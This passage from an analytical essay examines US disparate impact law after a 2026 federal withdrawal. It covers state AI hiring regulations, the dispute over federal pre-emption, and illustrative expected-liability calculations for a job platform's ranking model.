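The government's main argument is that liability for unequal pass rates gives employers an incentive to discriminate. Suppose 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women pass a hiring test, an impact ratio of 0.70. To defend the test, the employer might need a $100,000 study of whether it predicts performance, and could still lose in court. Passing four more women would raise the ratio to 0.80 at almost no cost, but the employer would then be selecting people by sex to avoid a claim of sex discrimination.

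The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the government may not pressure companies into racial choices that it could not order directly. It can cite the Supreme Court's warning in the 2015 housing case that liability without safeguards might lead defendants to adopt quotas. The Office would keep disparate impact only as a way of detecting probable intent, as the Court did with voting rights in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). Aptitude tests, criminal background checks and SAT scores would count as job-related unless the claimant showed otherwise. The claimant would also have to identify an alternative that works as well and costs no more.

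This reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, in which the employer lost even though the trial court had found no intent to discriminate. The Office replies that intent was a serious possibility there, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a test on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair point about the company, but the Supreme Court did not base its decision on it. Congress later enacted a legal standard based on job-relatedness and alternatives, with no mention of intent.

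Civil rights groups answer that the government has misdescribed disparate impact theory. Showing a disparity is only the first of three steps in a legal claim, whereas the April order refers to a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability Sources* quotes former federal equal employment officials, who say the theory covers only differences that are significant and unjustified. It also cites law professor Pauline Kim, who argues that removing a feature that biases an algorithm usually removes unfairness and is not "reverse discrimination". Former agency leaders called the Justice Department's opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

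On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare, and that their offices will keep enforcing them (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

For recommenders, the worry about balancing applies much more to LinkedIn's re-ranker than to a neutral change to the score, such as ignoring how quickly candidates reply to messages. A job board that can show that reply speed is unrelated to the job has a good reason to ignore it, regardless of how doing so changes the numbers.

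Balancing by group is also riskier for a company than the incentive argument implies. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups need no extra evidence to bring a Title VII claim, and Lucas has urged white men to come forward with complaints. The employer that passed four more women to avoid a discrimination claim by women would risk one by men instead.

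### What the states ask for

Several states have written disparate impact into their own law or applied it expressly to software.

| State | In force | Who must comply | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, regulations | 1 October 2025 | Employers and their agents | No discriminatory automated systems; keep related records for four years |
| New Jersey, regulations | 15 December 2025 | Employers, landlords and others | Justify neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group |
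| Illinois, HB 3773 | 1 January 2026 | Employers | No AI with discriminatory effects, no postcodes as proxies; tell people when AI is in use |
| Illinois, law of July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Employers | No criteria or methods with discriminatory effects, whether or not they use AI |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | 1 October 2026; fuller notices from October 2027 | Employers | AI is no defence to a discrimination claim; describe the tool and its data |
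| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Signed 14 May 2026 | Developers and deployers | Replaces the 2024 AI Act |

California's regulations cover more of the hiring supply chain than other states' do. They treat a vendor as an employer's agent if it performs functions such as recruiting or screening on the employer's behalf. Workday has spent years contesting in federal court whether a vendor that does this is an agent. The regulations also list targeting job advertisements as a use of an automated system, a stage that New York City's audit law doesn't cover.

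New Jersey's rules come closest to preserving the protections that federal agencies are abandoning. According to the law firm Clark Hill, they cover selection procedures, automated tools and other neutral practices. The second Illinois law does not require intent, and New York adopted a similar ban in late 2025, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *The State of Employment Law*. DCI Consulting found that some states have also formally adopted the Uniform Guidelines, so the four-fifths rule would remain in effect there after a federal repeal.

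*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) calls Connecticut's provision on employers' liability the strictest of any state. That may overstate the change, because blaming the software was never much of a defence to a disparate impact claim. Connecticut's law also lets the state's human rights commission consider whether an employer tested for bias. California's regulations likewise allow testing to be considered, but neither state promises immunity to employers that test. The rules still give companies a reason to test, even though the results could help a claimant, and in California the lack of a test can now count against them.

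Colorado's 2024 act banned AI systems that caused a disparate impact in important decisions about people, including decisions about jobs and housing, according to *A Deep Dive into Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act*, published by the National Association of Attorneys General. The state postponed the act and then replaced it. Mills reports that the new law requires developers and deployers to take "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but that was also the central duty of the old act, so Mills may be describing the old version.

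Texas prohibits AI systems designed to discriminate unlawfully, but disparate impact alone does not prove a violation.

The law firm Benesch considers state attorneys general the main public enforcers of AI rules now (*Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2*, 2026). In July 2025, less than three months after the federal order, Massachusetts settled with a student lender for $2.5 million over alleged failings that included its AI underwriting. FBT Gibbons sees the settlement as a sign that states will keep using disparate impact theory (*Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*). However, this is a single lending case, and the settlement also covered other consumer protection claims.

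Federal agencies can still weaken the states' efforts through funding, because many state and local agencies investigate housing complaints with HUD's money. In September 2025, HUD barred these agencies from pursuing disparate impact claims and threatened to decertify those that enforced certain broader state protections, according to the Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Joins Coalition Challenging Trump Administration's Attack*. Fifteen states and the District of Columbia sued in March 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *State AGs Sue HUD Over Guidance Narrowing Fair Housing Enforcement* (2026). They later agreed to drop the suit, according to Law360's *States Drop Suit Over HUD's Fair Housing Funding Changes*, so the case will not settle whether HUD may impose such conditions.

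### The federal order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which seeks a single national policy on AI. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states' broadband funding, and criticised Colorado's act by name. The April order had already directed the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate impact rules.

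A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Only Congress, or an agency using powers Congress gave it, can override one. Otherwise the government has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. That will be difficult here because Title VII expressly preserves state discrimination laws unless they require or permit something it forbids, and the Fair Housing Act has a similar clause. The government's best argument is that disparate impact rules force employers to use quotas and so to choose by race, which Title VII forbids, but a court would first have to agree that the rules have this effect.

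The order has not stopped states from legislating. Colorado and Connecticut passed their laws five months later, and Illinois followed in July. Federal pressure may have led Colorado's lawmakers to replace their act, but they had already postponed it before the order, so the order's effect is hard to isolate. NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* shows that opposition to federal pre-emption crosses party lines. Even a ban by Congress on state AI laws might not cover New Jersey's rules and the second Illinois law, because both apply to any neutral practice, with or without software.

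### Expected liability after the withdrawal

The platform in the earlier example faced a 2% yearly chance of a successful claim that would cost $10 million, plus $150,000 in defence costs, so its expected liability was $350,000. The table splits that risk by who sues, then adjusts it on the assumption that federal action almost stops while private and state suits become more likely. All the figures are invented for illustration.

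| Who sues | Cost if successful | Chance before | Chance after | Expected cost before | Expected cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | $5 million | 1.0% | 0.1% | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Private plaintiffs | $20 million | 0.6% | 0.8% | $120,000 | $160,000 |
| States | $7.5 million | 0.4% | 0.8% | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Total | | 2.0% | 1.7% | $200,000 | $225,000 |

With defence costs, expected liability rises from $350,000 to $375,000. A successful claim has become less likely, but the remaining claims cost more because a class action can cover years of applicants.

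The result depends on whether private plaintiffs and states bring more suits. If both stay at their old level, expected liability falls to $305,000. If only private suits increase, their yearly probability has to rise from 0.6% to about 0.83% to make up for the lost agency enforcement. The Workday case shows that large private suits are possible, but it began before the federal withdrawal, so it is weak evidence that more will follow. Cuts to fair housing groups are evidence against an increase, at least for housing.

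These differences can change whether a platform keeps the earlier redesign, which saves half of the expected liability by halving both the chance of a claim and the defence costs. If the redesign costs $160,000 a year, it pays for itself before the withdrawal, when it saves $175,000, and after the withdrawal if others step in, when it saves $187,500. If nobody steps in, it saves only $152,500. A platform that treats the law as a price will then cancel the redesign, while one that treats the law as a limit will keep it because the statutes still require the same thing.

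The design of the correction matters more than it used to. Suppose the redesign reorders candidates by sex and creates a 0.3% yearly chance of a $10 million claim by men who lost places. That lowers the redesign's value by $30,000, to $157,500 even if others step in, which no longer covers its cost. A neutral change to the model carries less of this risk.

The calculation also covers only one year, while a ranking system may stay in use for several. The next president takes office in January 2029 and could revoke both orders on the first day, though restoring deleted regulations would take longer. But the Supreme Court could also adopt the Justice Department's reading of Title VII, which would make private claims much harder to win.

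### Why a platform may build for the strictest state

A national platform could use one ranking model in California and New Jersey and another in Texas. The largest platforms have the most to gain from doing this. Suppose a job board earns $100 million a year, 40% of it in states with strict laws, and a less discriminatory model reduces revenue by 0.5%. Using that model everywhere costs $500,000 a year. Using it only in the strict states costs $200,000 in revenue, plus perhaps $400,000 to maintain two systems, so a single model is cheaper. For a board ten times as large with the same maintenance costs, using a single model costs $5 million and using two models costs $2.4 million.

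Even they have other reasons to use a single model. A remote job has no obvious location, and an applicant in Connecticut may apply to an employer in Texas. Benesch points out that attorneys general who act together can impose nationwide duties. California's law may also reach applicants in other states, as in the Workday case.

Running two models also gives plaintiffs evidence. A plaintiff in Texas who sues under Title VII may need to point to a less discriminatory alternative. If the platform already uses such a model in New Jersey, it has proved that the model exists, works and is affordable. The platform could argue that using the model in Texas would lose too much revenue, but it would have to explain why it accepts that loss in New Jersey.

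Notices and records are easier to vary by state. A platform can show Connecticut's disclosures only to users there, and it can keep records for four years only where California requires it. Extra caution against one kind of discrimination claim creates a risk of another mainly when a platform ranks by group. None of these state rules requires a platform to reorder candidates by race or sex, and a platform that did so everywhere would invite the federal claims that the EEOC still wants to bring.
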